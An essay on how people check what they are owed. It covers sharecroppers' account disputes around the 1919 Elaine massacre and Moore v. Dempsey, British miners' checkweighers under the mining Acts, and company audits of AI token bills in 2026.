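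Soldiers held several hundred black people in stockades, or more than a thousand by The Crisis's count. A prisoner needed a white man to vouch for him to get out, and planters refused to vouch for prisoners who had not given guarantees about work and wages. Black farmers who owned their land were generally held longest because they had no employer to speak for them. Wells-Barnett reports that when Ware's wife and 18 others were released from the jail at Helena, they were told to go back to work and not to join anything again without the consent of their lawyer or landlord.

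Estimates of the number of black people killed vary widely. The Crisis gave 25 to 50, and lawyers for the condemned men gave 50 to 100. White men in Helena told Walter White, whom the NAACP had sent to investigate, that more than 100 had been killed. Cooper (2018) gives over 200 in *Elaine, Arkansas Riot (1919)*. Five white people died.

No official seems to have made a full count of the dead. The army commander recorded two people killed by his troops. His figure excludes everyone the mobs killed, and it conflicts with a Memphis newspaper's report that soldiers killed many people. The killings took place across miles of open country, and survivors described mobs burning bodies. Many black families left the state afterwards, so a missing person might have died or fled.

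### The claim of a planned uprising

The county's white leaders formed a Committee of Seven to investigate. According to The Crisis, its members were two planters, a cotton dealer, a merchant, a banker, the sheriff and the mayor of Helena, so several belonged to the group whose accounts the sharecroppers wanted to examine. On 7 October the committee's spokesman, a planter named E. M. Allen, announced that the union had planned an insurrection and existed to band black people together "for the purpose of killing white people".

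Some evidence supported this. Merchants in Helena reported large sales of guns to black customers, and the union's guards were armed. At Ware's trial, a member of the Elaine lodge testified that its leaders had passed around the names of white men they meant to kill. Ware denied it.

The testimony is very weak evidence because jailers tortured witnesses. Alf Banks, one of the condemned men, swore that they whipped him and gave him electric shocks until he agreed to testify falsely against others. Two white members of the posse, T. K. Jones and H. F. Smiddy, swore in 1921 that they had taken part in torture at the jail.

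Self-defence is a simpler explanation for the guns. White mobs had attacked black people in Chicago and Washington that summer, and The Crisis says that black families in Phillips County were preparing to defend their homes. The posse met little resistance around Elaine, even though black residents there outnumbered white ones by about ten to one. It would probably have met more if hundreds of armed men had been ready to rise. White concluded that the insurrection existed only in white people's imagination.

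A newspaper article quoted by the history website Bunk said that the slaughter was to begin with 21 prominent white men, the same number as the landowners the union had identified as possible defendants. The match may be a coincidence, but the union's list of defendants could have become a list of intended victims as the story spread, or while someone was whipping a prisoner for names. The prosecution itself seems to have connected the alleged killings with the accounts, since Ware, in his denials under cross-examination, mentioned whether the men on the list made "proper settlements".

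### The trials and *Moore v. Dempsey*

A grand jury charged 122 black people, and the trials began on 3 November. By 5 November, all-white juries had convicted twelve men of murder, and the court had sentenced them to death. The trial of one group took about 45 minutes, and the jury reached its verdict in less than five. Their court-appointed lawyer hadn't consulted them beforehand and called no witnesses. After seeing these results, 65 other defendants accepted plea bargains with sentences of up to 21 years.

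The twelve men's appeals took more than five years. Scipio Africanus Jones, a black lawyer from Little Rock, led much of the work, with help from the NAACP. Six of the men went free because the state failed to retry them in time. The other six men's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923).

Arkansas had argued that their petition gave no grounds for relief even if everything in it was true, so the Court assumed that it was. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a mob had dominated the trial and the state's courts had failed to correct this, the convictions were void. A federal judge had to examine the facts for himself.

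Justice McReynolds dissented, partly because the complete record from the state courts showed no irregularity. The transcript showed a lawyer, a jury and a verdict, but it was unlikely to show that jailers had tortured the witnesses, or what the crowd would have done to a juror who voted to acquit. Those claims rested on affidavits, many from the prisoners themselves, and McReynolds distrusted them for that reason. The majority decided that a judge from outside the state system should test them.

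Bratton, whom the croppers had hired to examine their accounts, helped to argue the case. The opinion mentions their complaint of extortion by landowners, but sets it aside as not directly relevant to the trial. No federal judge held the new hearing, because Jones negotiated the men's release instead. Governor McRae commuted their death sentences in November 1923, and they left jail in January 1925, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Moore v. Dempsey*.

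### What happened to the accounts

None of these histories or court papers records a sharecropper who received the accounting. UALR says the massacre stopped the legal effort. Some families lost their own papers too. According to Wells-Barnett, the mob that searched Ware's house took his books and his accounts with the people who worked for him.

Frank Moore, one of the condemned men, had farmed on shares near Elaine. When his wife came back to gather the crop and pay what they owed, the landlord told her he would kill her if she didn't leave. The Knox family worked ten acres for two-thirds of the crop and made six bales, the smallest weighing 550 pounds. After Knox's arrest, the firm of Longnecker and Jackson said he owed $606. It credited $246 for two bales, took the other four after his wife picked them, and told her she still owed $25.

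If the firm added no new charges, it must have credited $335 for the last four bales. The price this implies depends on whether it had already taken out the landlord's third:

| Cotton, at 550 pounds a bale | Credit | Price if the credit covers the whole crop | Price if it covers the family's two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two bales | $246 | 22.4 cents | 33.5 cents |
| Last four bales | $335 | 15.2 cents | 22.8 cents |

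An itemised statement would have shown which column was right. Either way, the prices are well below the 44½ cents Ware had found in Helena. Wells-Barnett calculated that at 45 cents the six bales would have cleared the debt and left more than $800, but she did not subtract the landlord's third. After that share, the family would still have been about $384 ahead.

Her larger totals need more caution. She valued the twelve men's cotton at $86,050 by assuming a bale to the acre, but the Knoxes had made only six bales on ten acres. At their yield, the same land would have produced cotton worth about $57,000, some of which belonged to the landlords. She was also writing to save the men's lives, and most of her figures came from them and their families.

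The planters may have acted mainly for reasons other than keeping their account books from the sharecroppers. Cotton pickers were refusing to work without higher wages, black soldiers had come home less willing to defer to white people, and fear of Bolshevism was at its height. Pratt said he had stopped at Hoop Spur on his way to make an arrest elsewhere. But whatever started the violence, the arrests and prosecutions ended the suit. The county jailed the clients and the man collecting their fees, and its grand jury treated his work as a crime.

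The union soon fell apart, and white residents used threats and sometimes violence to discourage another. Facing South (1974) recounts that when sharecroppers in Arkansas organised again fifteen years later, Isaac Shaw told them about Elaine. He argued that the new union had to include white members, because black croppers who organised alone would invite another slaughter.

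## Coal miners who won the right to check the weighing

British coal miners had a complaint much like that of the sharecroppers who sought accounts at Elaine, and Parliament gave them a remedy. Mine owners paid many miners by the amount of coal they cut. The owner's employee weighed or measured the coal at the surface while the miners were still underground, and their pay depended on the figure he recorded. From 1860, the miners at a pit could appoint their own checkweigher, or checkweighman, to stand at the scale and keep a second record. Many owners tried to get rid of him, and Parliament was still closing gaps in the law in 1894.

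### What a light tub cost

Miners sent their coal up in tubs. The owner's man could record less coal than a tub held, or refuse to pay for the tub. An MP named Lancaster told the House of Commons that the banksman, the official at the pit's mouth, would declare a whole tub forfeited if he thought it wasn't properly full. At some pits nobody weighed the coal, and the owner paid for each tub based on an estimate of what it held. Lancaster said that tubs generally held a good deal more than the estimate (Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, 27 June 1872).

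Owners had an honest reason for some deductions. Miners paid by weight could earn more by sending up stone with the coal, and the Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, pointed out that an owner's reputation depended on selling coal free of stone.

To see what was at stake, take a miner who fills 40 tubs a week, each holding half a ton (1,120 pounds), at 18 pence a ton. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not figures from a real pit. He sends up 20 tons and has earned 360 pence, or 30 shillings. Now suppose the owner's man enters every tub 28 pounds light. With 2,240 pounds to the ton, the weekly loss is

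$$40 \times \frac{28}{2240} \times 18 = 9 \text{ pence}$$

That loss is 2.5 per cent of the miner's pay, and he would have great trouble noticing it from underground. An accurate scale can produce the same loss, because the weigher subtracts the weight of the empty tub, called the tare, and the owner's figure for the tare may be 28 pounds too high. Forfeiting one tub each week also costs the miner 9 pence.

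At a pit with 300 such miners, the owner would get 150 tons a week for nothing, or 7,500 tons in a year of 50 weeks. According to Hansard, Benjamin Pickard, a miners' MP, gave a similar figure in the Commons in 1886. He said deductions at some collieries had come to 7,000 tons a year, though some of that weight must have been stone rather than coal.

A checkweigher was cheap by comparison. If the 300 men paid him what each of them earned, 30 shillings a week, each would owe 1.2 pence a week to protect 9 pence. At a pit with only 40 men, his wage would have used up everything he saved them.

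### The Act of 1860

In 1859 miners in South Yorkshire fought bitter disputes over the weighing of their coal, and several collieries gave in and accepted a checkweigher. The miners' union then pressed for a law. According to *Coal Mines Inspection*, a nineteenth-century history, high wages at the time helped the men pay for local associations and send delegates to London.

The Act of 1860, a compromise, gave the miners at each pit the right to appoint a checkweigher at their own expense, but they had to choose a man who already worked there. The owner therefore employed the man who was supposed to check his weighing, and could dismiss him.

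This soon happened to John Normansell, who had worked in mines since he was seven and could not write his own name when he married. Hemingfield Colliery's *The Struggle* recounts that he won the post of checkweighman at Wharncliffe Silkstone Colliery in 1859. After the Act passed, his employer dismissed him and barred him from the pit's mouth. The employer was liable to a fine for this but appealed to the Court of Queen's Bench. The union had to pay for two years of litigation, which few miners could have afforded alone, to get Normansell back to the scale.

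Other owners let the checkweigher stay but kept him too far from the machine to read it, or fenced in the weights so that he couldn't see them clearly. *Coal Mines Inspection* concludes that the clause had not worked as intended and that weighing was still in many cases "arbitrary and unsatisfactory". It also says that the miners exaggerated their grievances, so its conclusion doesn't come from bias in their favour.

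### Whether Parliament should interfere

The Act of 1872 required mine owners, with some exemptions, to pay by weight when a miner's pay depended on his output. Henry Fawcett, an economist and MP, wanted to remove the clause. He argued that miners had recently used their combined strength to win pay rises of as much as 25 per cent and could get fair weighing with half the effort. He also argued that they would stop relying on themselves if they depended on Parliament, and he thought it inconsistent to give working men the vote and then legislate for them as if they were children.

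Events in South Yorkshire partly support Fawcett, since miners there had won checkweighers before any law gave them the right. But they had a union, and many miners elsewhere had none. Alderman Lawrence replied that Fawcett's argument would leave the weak at the mercy of the strong. He added that Parliament already required coal merchants to sell by weight and provide scales so that customers could test what they bought. Many miners were still asking for similar protection.

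The owners in the debate disagreed about how much trouble the old system had caused. A Mr Elliot, an MP with experience of collieries, said that payment by measure had led to more disputes than anything else in their management. Joseph Pease, who also knew the trade, said he had never known a strike over it. Fothergill said his own men often tested his weighing machine, and he was glad they did because he had nothing to hide. An honest owner had something to gain from a check, since his men could not otherwise tell him from a dishonest one.

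### Two apples and a paper notice

The 1872 Act still confined the miners' choice to the owner's own employees. Owners could also ask magistrates to remove a checkweigher, on grounds loose enough to cover almost anything. John Wilson, a former miner making his first speech in the Commons in 1886, described a checkweigher who lost his post for taking two apples from the manager's garden. Pickard knew of another who wanted to call a meeting at the pit. He wasn't free to tell the men about it, so he stuck one notice on his chest and another on his back. That counted as misconduct, and he had to find other work.

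Many of the scales also went unchecked. Pickard said that most inspectors of weights and measures believed they had no power to test the machines at collieries, although the 1872 Act gave them that power. In Lancashire the police were responsible for inspecting weights. An MP's question in Hansard for 21 May 1886 suggests that the police around Ormskirk had skipped colliery scales because the owners didn't use them for sales to the public.

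Parliament changed the rules on appointing and paying checkweighers in 1886, and brought them into a general mining law the following year. The Irish Statute Book's *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887* (Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom) contains a much more careful scheme than the one of 1860:

- Miners could choose anyone, including a man who had never worked for the owner.
- The checkweigher could test the weighing machine and check the tare of the tubs. An owner's weigher who tampered with either to prevent a correct account committed an offence.
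- If the two weighers disagreed about a deduction for stone, a third person decided. If the sides couldn't agree on that person, the chairman of a local court named him.
- An owner who wanted the checkweigher gone had to persuade a court that he had obstructed the work or gone beyond his duties at the mine. The manager's apples would probably not have been enough. Even if the owner succeeded, the men could appoint someone else.
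- An inspector had to examine the scales at least once every six months.

The Act also dealt with miners who wouldn't pay. Every man at the pit benefited from accurate weighing, so each had a reason to leave the cost to the others. In the example above, if only 100 of the 300 men contributed, they would owe 3.6 pence each instead of 1.2. Charles James, the MP for Merthyr Tydfil, had proposed in committee that a checkweigher appointed by a majority could recover a share of his wage from every miner whose pay depended on the weighing, including those who joined the pit later (Hansard, 11 June 1886). The 1887 Act adopted this proposal and required the majority to vote by ballot.

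### The gap that Scottish owners found

An owner now had to go to court to dismiss the checkweigher, but he could still dismiss the rest of the workforce. In Lanarkshire, several owners refused to accept the checkweigher their workers had chosen and threatened to close the pit if the workers insisted. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, held that this was not illegal, according to a question in Hansard for 28 July 1891. The Home Secretary said he was aware of these facts. The Lord Advocate, the government's chief law officer in Scotland, later conceded that the law did not effectively secure the right to appoint a checkweigher, according to Hansard for 14 September 1893.

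On 14 August 1894, the Home Secretary, H. H. Asquith, told the Commons that Scottish employers had dismissed whole workforces and refused to take the men back unless they gave up their checkweigher, though he knew of no such case in England (Hansard). Parliament then made it an offence for an owner or manager to use threats, bribes, promises or notice of dismissal to influence the appointment of a checkweigher. The clause, listed in the Irish Statute Book as *Penalty for interference with office of check weigher*, also covered attempts to stop the men from reappointing someone.

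Miners still faced smaller obstacles. A court in Ayr ruled that employers needn't recognise a checkweighman because the union's secretary had notified them of his election on the men's behalf. An MP raised the decision in Parliament on 28 February 1889 (Hansard). The *Coal Mines (Weighing of Minerals) Act, 1905* (Irish Statute Book) provided for whoever had chaired the meeting to formally declare the appointment. It also let miners appoint a deputy, so the weighing no longer went unwatched when the checkweighman was ill. The *Checkweighing in Various Industries Act, 1919* (Irish Statute Book) extended the right to workers in other industries.

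### Did the miners earn more?

Direct evidence that pay rose is hard to find. The owners' long resistance suggests that checkweighers cost them money, but even an owner who weighed every tub correctly might not have wanted one at his pit. The job suited men who were honest, quick with figures and hard to bully, and the same qualities made good union leaders. Normansell later became secretary of the South Yorkshire miners' union, which grew from 2,000 members to 20,000 in eight years.

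The miners' willingness to pay is somewhat better evidence, because men who had watched a checkweigher at work could vote on whether to keep paying for one. But at many pits the checkweigher was also the union's local secretary, and the levy on the whole pit covered his wage. Some of the majority may have been voting to have a union secretary paid for by the whole pit.

As with honest books for sharecroppers, more accurate weighing may not have raised average pay by the full amount of the old shortfall, because an owner facing a weak union could offer a lower price per ton in the next negotiation. But it would still have mattered to individual miners, since forfeited tubs and careless readings didn't affect everyone equally. It also meant that both sides used the same measure of a ton when they bargained over the price.

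The Acts seem at first to have shifted disputes from the weight of the coal to the checkweigher. But by 1886 Pease, who had opposed compulsory weighing in 1872 because he thought Parliament should not interfere, told the Commons that complaints against checkweighers were very rare. He now wanted them to be entirely the miners' servants. He was speaking from his own experience and before the reforms of 1886 and 1887, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the men who checked the owners' figures.

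### Why a man at the scale was enough

Once a tub had passed over the scale, its coal was mixed with everyone else's and nobody could weigh it again, so a witness had to be present at the weighing. Scottish Shale's *Checkweighman* describes how this worked in the Scottish shale mines, which came under the same law. The checkweigher entered each weight in his own book against the miner's name and number, and agreed the figure with the owner's weigher. They could settle a disagreement while the tub was still in front of them. When a sharecropper disputed flour at settling time, his family had long since eaten it, so nobody could check it.

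The checkweigher could do little more than record the weights and tell each miner what his coal had weighed. Any further action was up to the miner or the union. The 1887 Act barred the checkweigher from interfering with the weighing, which usually went ahead without him if he was absent. This must have made the arrangement easier for owners to accept, because he couldn't stop production.

He also had only one kind of fact to establish. The miner already knew the price per ton, so an accurate weight, less any deduction for stone, told him what the owner owed. A man with a notebook at the cotton gin could have settled only one of the figures in a sharecropper's account. To check the rest, he would have needed to follow the landlord to the cotton buyer and spend much of the year in the plantation store. (A customer of an AI company can't station anyone beside the provider's servers at all,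 though researchers have looked for technical substitutes.)

In Lancashire's cotton industry, the arithmetic itself was hard. Employers paid by the piece from published price lists, and the one for spinning in Bolton ran to 85 pages. An ordinary worker could read the list and still be unable to work out his wage. From 1861 the unions began to choose their secretaries by competitive examination, so that the workers had someone who could calculate wages as well as the employer could.

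Miners could defend their rights politically in a way that black sharecroppers could not. Many miners could vote, and in 1874 two of their leaders were elected to the House of Commons. When mine owners found a gap in the law, miners told MPs, who asked ministers to close it.

### The Freedmen's Bureau

For a few years, freed workers in the American South could turn to an outside official. Congress created the Freedmen's Bureau in March 1865, and its agents approved labour contracts and heard complaints about unpaid wages and shares. They could also order a planter to pay, while checkweighers had no power to order payment.

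An agent seldom saw the cotton weighed or the supplies handed over, so when a worker complained at the end of the season, the agent often had to choose between the planter's book and the worker's memory. The Bureau never had more than about 900 agents for the whole South, and they were also responsible for relief and schools. They depended on soldiers to enforce their decisions while the army was rapidly sending its men home.

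The agents did not answer to the workers either. Many thought their first duty was to get the plantations producing again, and they pressed freed people to sign contracts on whatever terms planters offered. In Georgia, the Bureau appointed local white civilians as agents, who had to keep living among the planters they were judging.

The workers couldn't keep the Bureau going either. President Andrew Johnson tried to block its extension in 1866. Congress overrode him but ended most of the Bureau's work, including its supervision of labour contracts, at the end of 1868. When southern legislatures began to strengthen landlords' liens in 1871, workers no longer had a Bureau agent to review their settlements.

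## Company audits of AI bills in 2026

A company that buys AI by the token has no one at the provider's servers to check the token count, but it can log its own requests and pay someone to compare the log with the bill. In 2026 the start-up Vaudit did this for 60 companies and reported errors in about 5 per cent of what they had spent. OpenAI and Anthropic denied making billing errors, but providers refunded much of the disputed money.

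### How a bill adds up

Providers charge separately for what goes into a model and what comes out. If a customer sends the same long document with every request, the provider can keep the results of processing it in a temporary store, called a cache, and charge less for the repeated text. Output costs several times as much as input, and hidden reasoning counts as output. For a single request,

$$\text{charge} = n_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cache}} + (n_{\text{visible}} + n_{\text{hidden}})\,p_{\text{out}}$$

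where each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price per token.

Take Claude Sonnet 5. From September 2026 it costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs models from several developers. Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, which is a common discount. A coding agent that rereads a large program might then run up this charge:

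| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Charge | Can the customer recount it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 20,000 | $3.00 | 6.0 cents | Yes, from the text it sent |
| Cached input | 80,000 | $0.30 | 2.4 cents | The text, but not whether the cache still held it |
| Visible answer | 1,000 | $15.00 | 1.5 cents | Yes, from the text it received |
| Hidden reasoning | 6,000 | $15.00 | 9.0 cents | No |
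| Total | 107,000 | | 18.9 cents | |

The new input and the visible answer cost 7.5 cents, so the customer can recount about 40 per cent of the charge. Even that count may be wrong if the provider added its own instructions to the request.

If the provider mistakenly charged full price for the 80,000 cached tokens, that line would rise from 2.4 cents to 24 and the total would more than double. Hidden reasoning makes up nearly half the bill, even though the example assumes relatively little of it. At 25 hidden tokens for each visible one, the low end of what Sun and colleagues measured, the reasoning alone would cost 37.5 cents.

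A bill can apply the wrong price even if every token count is correct. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* gives prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model. A provider that billed Sonnet's answer at Fable's prices would charge 63 cents for this request. A sudden rise in cost may be legitimate, however. Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10 per million tokens until the end of August, when a price increase raised the cost of the same request from 12.6 cents to 18.9 cents.

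### What Vaudit found

Vaudit began by checking advertising bills and moved into AI bills after auditing its own AI use. Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), an interview with its head of product, Deepak Kumar, describes the method. Vaudit takes a record of each request from the customer's systems, recounts the tokens, and compares the result with the provider's billing data and the rates in the customer's contract. It files claims for wrong rates and confirmed faults, and puts small mismatches in a separate queue.

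Outlook Business reports that Vaudit's review covered $34 million of invoices from March to June 2026, and names Panasonic, HP and Honda among the companies affected. Vaudit flagged about $1.7 million in alleged errors, mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On average, each company had spent about $567,000, of which Vaudit flagged about $28,000. The technology news site The Information reported the findings under the headline "Anthropic Customers Find Errant Charges, Auditing Startup Says", which Vaudit now displays on its website.

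Vaudit had a financial interest in a high figure, since in July its website advertised a fee of 30 per cent of whatever the company recovered. Vaudit's figures imply that providers returned 80 per cent of the $1.7 million, or $1.36 million. At a 30 per cent fee, Vaudit would have kept $408,000 and its customers $952,000, or 2.8 per cent of what they had spent.

By September Vaudit had switched from taking a percentage to charging a fixed monthly fee. It still has a reason to find errors, because on its larger plans it returns the fee for any quarter in which refunds and the spending it blocked total less than twice that fee.

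The 60 companies weren't a random sample either. A firm that trusts its bills is less likely to hire an auditor, so the error rate among all customers is probably lower than the rate Vaudit found. There is one reason it could be higher: recounting tokens can't expose a false count of hidden reasoning. (Researchers have looked for other ways to test those counts.)

Vaudit is inconsistent about what its 5 per cent figure measures. In July its website listed it as the average recovery, but Kumar describes it as the share of spending with something wrong. He says providers credit back about 80 per cent of that, which would make the average recovery about 4 per cent.

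The checks also vary in strength. For OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, Vaudit says it compares charges with the provider's own event logs. This would catch an invoice that does not match the log, but not an error in the log itself. For Google, Vaudit looks at patterns of use and admits that the evidence is weaker.

### Retries, wrong rates and wrong routing

According to Outlook Business, The Information's report blamed AI agents that kept retrying tasks they were getting wrong without the customer knowing. Kumar agrees that these "retry storms" were the most common pattern, but says the largest share of errors came from the providers. Both could be true if the providers' mistakes were less frequent than retries but cost more.

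The cause matters because a useless retry is not necessarily a billing error. If an agent sends the 18.9-cent request 200 times without success, the provider's chips still do the work 200 times, and the customer properly owes $37.80. Large companies make this mistake too. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* explains that faulty ordinary software usually crashes, whereas a badly configured AI job keeps running and adding to the bill. Such a job can run for five months before anyone connects it to the invoice.

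Charges that look alike in a monthly total can have quite different causes:

| What happened | Did the provider do the work it billed for? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's agent repeated a useless request | Yes | The customer's log |
| The provider charged for a request it never answered | No | Error messages in the customer's log, compared with the bill |
| The provider used the wrong rate | Yes, at the wrong price | The contract and an itemised bill |
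| A cheaper model answered than the one on the bill | Only the cheaper work | The provider's record of which model ran |
| The provider charged twice for one request | Once | A request number beside each charge |
| The provider charged full price for cached text | No, it reused earlier work | The provider's cache record |

Customers have complained publicly about several of these. In *BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes losing credits each time a request failed because the server had no capacity. These were also failed retries, but the model never worked on them. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image started billing at unsupported "Priority PayGo" SKU*, another user says Google began charging a premium rate for image requests on 27 March, doubling the cost, although the customer hadn't changed any code since 19 March. Neither post proves a fault, but both customers had enough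 detail to dispute the charges.

Kumar says that Vaudit doesn't file claims for an agent's loops because the provider did serve those requests. It isn't clear whether the $1.7 million includes charges for loops. Kumar lists retries among his examples of billing violations, and Outlook Business applies the 80 per cent refund rate only to the fees that customers contested. If loops made up half of the $1.7 million, claims would have covered $850,000 and refunds would have come to about $680,000, or 2 per cent of the spending under review.

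Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had seen no evidence to support the claims. A provider may refund a large customer to keep its business without agreeing that the charge was wrong, so the refunds don't disprove the companies' statements. But a provider that refunds four-fifths of contested charges must at least think many of them aren't worth defending.

Vaudit's claim about routing is harder to support. Kumar says that wrong routing, in which one model answers and the customer pays for another, made up a quarter to a third of the overcharges Vaudit flagged in April, and that Anthropic later published a report confirming a routing problem in the same period. But Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April, describes three faults, none involving routing. It also says the API, the interface customers' software uses to call the models, was unaffected.

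Anthropic did admit to a different routing error that April. Users found that some work in Claude Code was charged to a separate pay-as-you-go bill instead of their monthly subscription if their project's history mentioned a file called HERMES.md. Hermes is a rival agent program, and the name had apparently triggered a check meant to detect such programs. An Anthropic employee, posting as trq_ on the forum Hacker News, promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit. Kumar may have had this case in mind, but a charge to the wrong account doesn't show that the wrong model answered.

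### Errors that providers admitted

In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), a Google Gemini customer reported that daily costs had jumped around 7 April from a few thousand Korean won to between 150,000 and 200,000, while the number of requests fell slightly. Google replied in the same thread that a billing fault had overcharged customers who let the model use Google Search between 7 and 14 April. It said it had fixed the fault and was working on corrections.

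The spending caps that should have limited the damage didn't work. Google had announced them only on 16 March, seven months after an earlier error charged customers for image tokens the model never generated. That error left some developers with bills of more than $70,000, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

On the day Google announced the caps, it also corrected a billing mistake. A Google employee explained in *URGENT* (2026), another forum thread, that Google had accidentally not charged some customers for thinking tokens (its name for reasoning tokens). Google would not bill them for those tokens or refund the new, higher charges.

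The explanation does not fully account for one customer's figures. junkx (2026), a developer who said that costs had quadrupled, quoted another customer whose calculations had matched Google's charges until mid-March and then stopped matching. Those calculations included the thinking tokens that Google reported. If Google had been reporting the free tokens, the customer's figure should have been higher than the charges before the fix and matched them afterwards. Google may have left the free tokens out of both its reports and its bills, then kept omitting them from the reports after it began to charge for them.

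Amazon's error was larger. Damiano Giorgi, an engineer at the Italian consultancy beSharp, was testing Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, through a new part of Bedrock called Mantle. beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool* gives his account. The billing system recorded 77,228,206 units of a thousand input tokens each, at $0.0006 a unit:

$$77{,}228{,}206 \times \$0.0006 = \$46{,}336.92$$

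AWS should have recorded about 77 million single tokens, which would have cost $46.34. With the other charges and tax, Giorgi's bill passed $58,000. The charges began on 17 February, though Vaudit dates the error to March 2026. Giorgi received his first alert a week after they began. He had set an alarm at $100, but the total was over $56,000 by the time the billing data reached it.

Giorgi's software had counted about 72.1 million tokens. He also showed AWS that his count matched the bill to within 0.2 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2, which he had used through an older part of Bedrock. AWS corrected the bill and the underlying fault within days.

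Giorgi's log worked well against a thousandfold error, but it would have been much less useful against a small one. Amazon's figure divided by a thousand is still 7 per cent higher than his. The difference was worth about $3, so nobody had much reason to pursue it, but it is larger than the error rate Vaudit reported. His software also relied on Amazon's own token counts, which it added up as the servers sent them back with each answer. It could therefore show that the billing system had misread those counts, but not that the counts were right.

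In July AWS made another mistake with units, this time across its whole cloud business. The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026) reports that some customers saw estimates, not invoices, of more than a quadrillion dollars. AWS's alarms detected the problem within eight minutes but didn't alert its engineers, who learned of it from customers four and a half hours later. Some companies saw large but believable increases and had more reason to worry than those with quadrillion-dollar estimates.

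That month Anthropic also sent a Korean developer an invoice for $16.6 million. Sohail (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* that the developer's dashboard showed a charge of $0.00. Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system and said it had taken no money, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

One of the faults in Anthropic's April report affected Claude Code from 26 March to 10 April. Claude Code kept discarding old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This changed the text it sent, so the cache no longer matched and the model had to process everything again. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers used up their allowances faster than expected. The meter may still have been accurate, since the servers did the extra work. Anthropic later reset every subscriber's allowance.

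None of these cases suggests deliberate overcharging. Most came from a new feature or a software change, and a thousandfold overcharge is unlikely to be deliberate because the customer is bound to notice it. Customers spotted most of the overcharges before the provider said anything in public, but that may be because errors that providers catch early don't become forum threads. Complaints also don't show whether mistakes usually favour the provider, since few people complain about getting free tokens.

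### What customers can inspect

A provider's dashboard usually breaks spending down by day and by model. AWS also lets Bedrock customers switch on a log that saves each request and answer with its token counts, although the log is off by default and may store sensitive data. Customers can also label each team's spending and set alarms. In August 2026, AWS extended its automatic warnings about unusual spending to models from other companies, including Claude (AWS, 2026).

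All of these rely on Amazon's own measurements. When the billing for Mantle went wrong, the charts of token use stayed empty for days, which looked much like no use at all. Giorgi recommends that a company record the counts returned with each answer, store them on a system it controls, and automatically compare them with the bill. He estimates that the comparison takes about twenty lines of code, though collecting the data takes a few days.

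Many companies have not audited their AI bills. Kumar says that the recount is quick and that the delay comes from gathering the customer's records, especially where several teams use AI and nobody keeps a central log. Some companies buy their AI through a cloud service such as AWS, so the charge is part of a larger bill that a different department pays.

Contracts help with rates. A customer who has agreed a price can check it against the invoice without any special software. But Kumar says that an invoice doesn't show which model served a request or how the provider billed cached tokens, and Vaudit's founder, Michael Hahn, told The Information that customers often lack "independent visibility into which model actually handled a request". (Researchers have developed tests for that too.)

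Large customers' contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many include a right to examine the provider's original logs. Vaudit's method suggests that this right is rare or seldom used. Kumar describes working from the customer's records, the provider's billing data and the agreed rates, and never mentions inspecting the provider's servers.

### Who gets a refund

These customers may seem too well placed to be compared with sharecroppers, since they have logs and contracts, get refunds for most of the charges they contest, and can switch providers. Much of that is true of the companies in Vaudit's review. A firm with $28,000 in alleged errors can afford an auditor, and its provider has a good reason to keep it happy.

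Small customers have had a harder time. Vecchioni (2026), in *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, disputed roughly $180 of charges from a period when he was away. He wrote to Anthropic on 7 March and followed up three times, but by 8 April he had not heard from a human. A Gemini customer in the April thread had used €10 worth of the model and owed another €290 for searches. Google took €200 from the customer's card, and a support agent promised a partial refund without saying how much. Google later said it had emailed the affected customers but was still working on the corrections.

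In the HERMES.md case, users quoted an earlier reply in which Anthropic's support service said it was "unable to issue compensation" for technical errors that misdirected charges. Anthropic issued the refunds after the case had attracted a lot of attention online. The employee who announced them said that the support system wasn't set up to pass such a complex fault to engineers. One commenter in the same thread claimed that Anthropic had suspended their account within a day of a complaint about double billing, though nothing there shows that the complaint was the reason.

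People whose provider refunds them promptly seldom write about it, so these posts can't show how often small customers fail to get refunds. Giorgi got his money back through AWS's basic support plan. But he is an engineer with his own figures, a prominent member of AWS's user community and an employee of an AWS partner firm, and most people with a wrong bill have none of those advantages.

Audits are also too expensive for small bills, as checkweighers were for small pits. Five per cent of a $200 monthly bill is $10, and an auditor taking 30 per cent of that would earn $3. Cheap software may partly replace an audit. NeverPayTwice's *A meter for your AI API bill* advertises a program that costs $9.99 to start and then $2.99 a month. It runs on the customer's computer, records the cost of each request and flags duplicate charges. It can prepare the evidence for a claim, but the customer still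 has to get an answer from the provider.

Subscribers have less to check than customers billed by the token, because they pay a fixed monthly price for an allowance and the provider decides how much use it covers. Some subscribers are suing Anthropic over how it marketed the allowances on its most expensive plans. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the case, arguing that the subscribers ignore what it actually promised. An exact token count wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how many tokens the subscribers had bought.

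### Changing supplier

Businesses seem able to put pressure on prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes widespread alarm at the cost of AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Futurism reports that Microsoft began cancelling its Claude Code licences. Outlook Business mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning large price cuts to win each other's customers.

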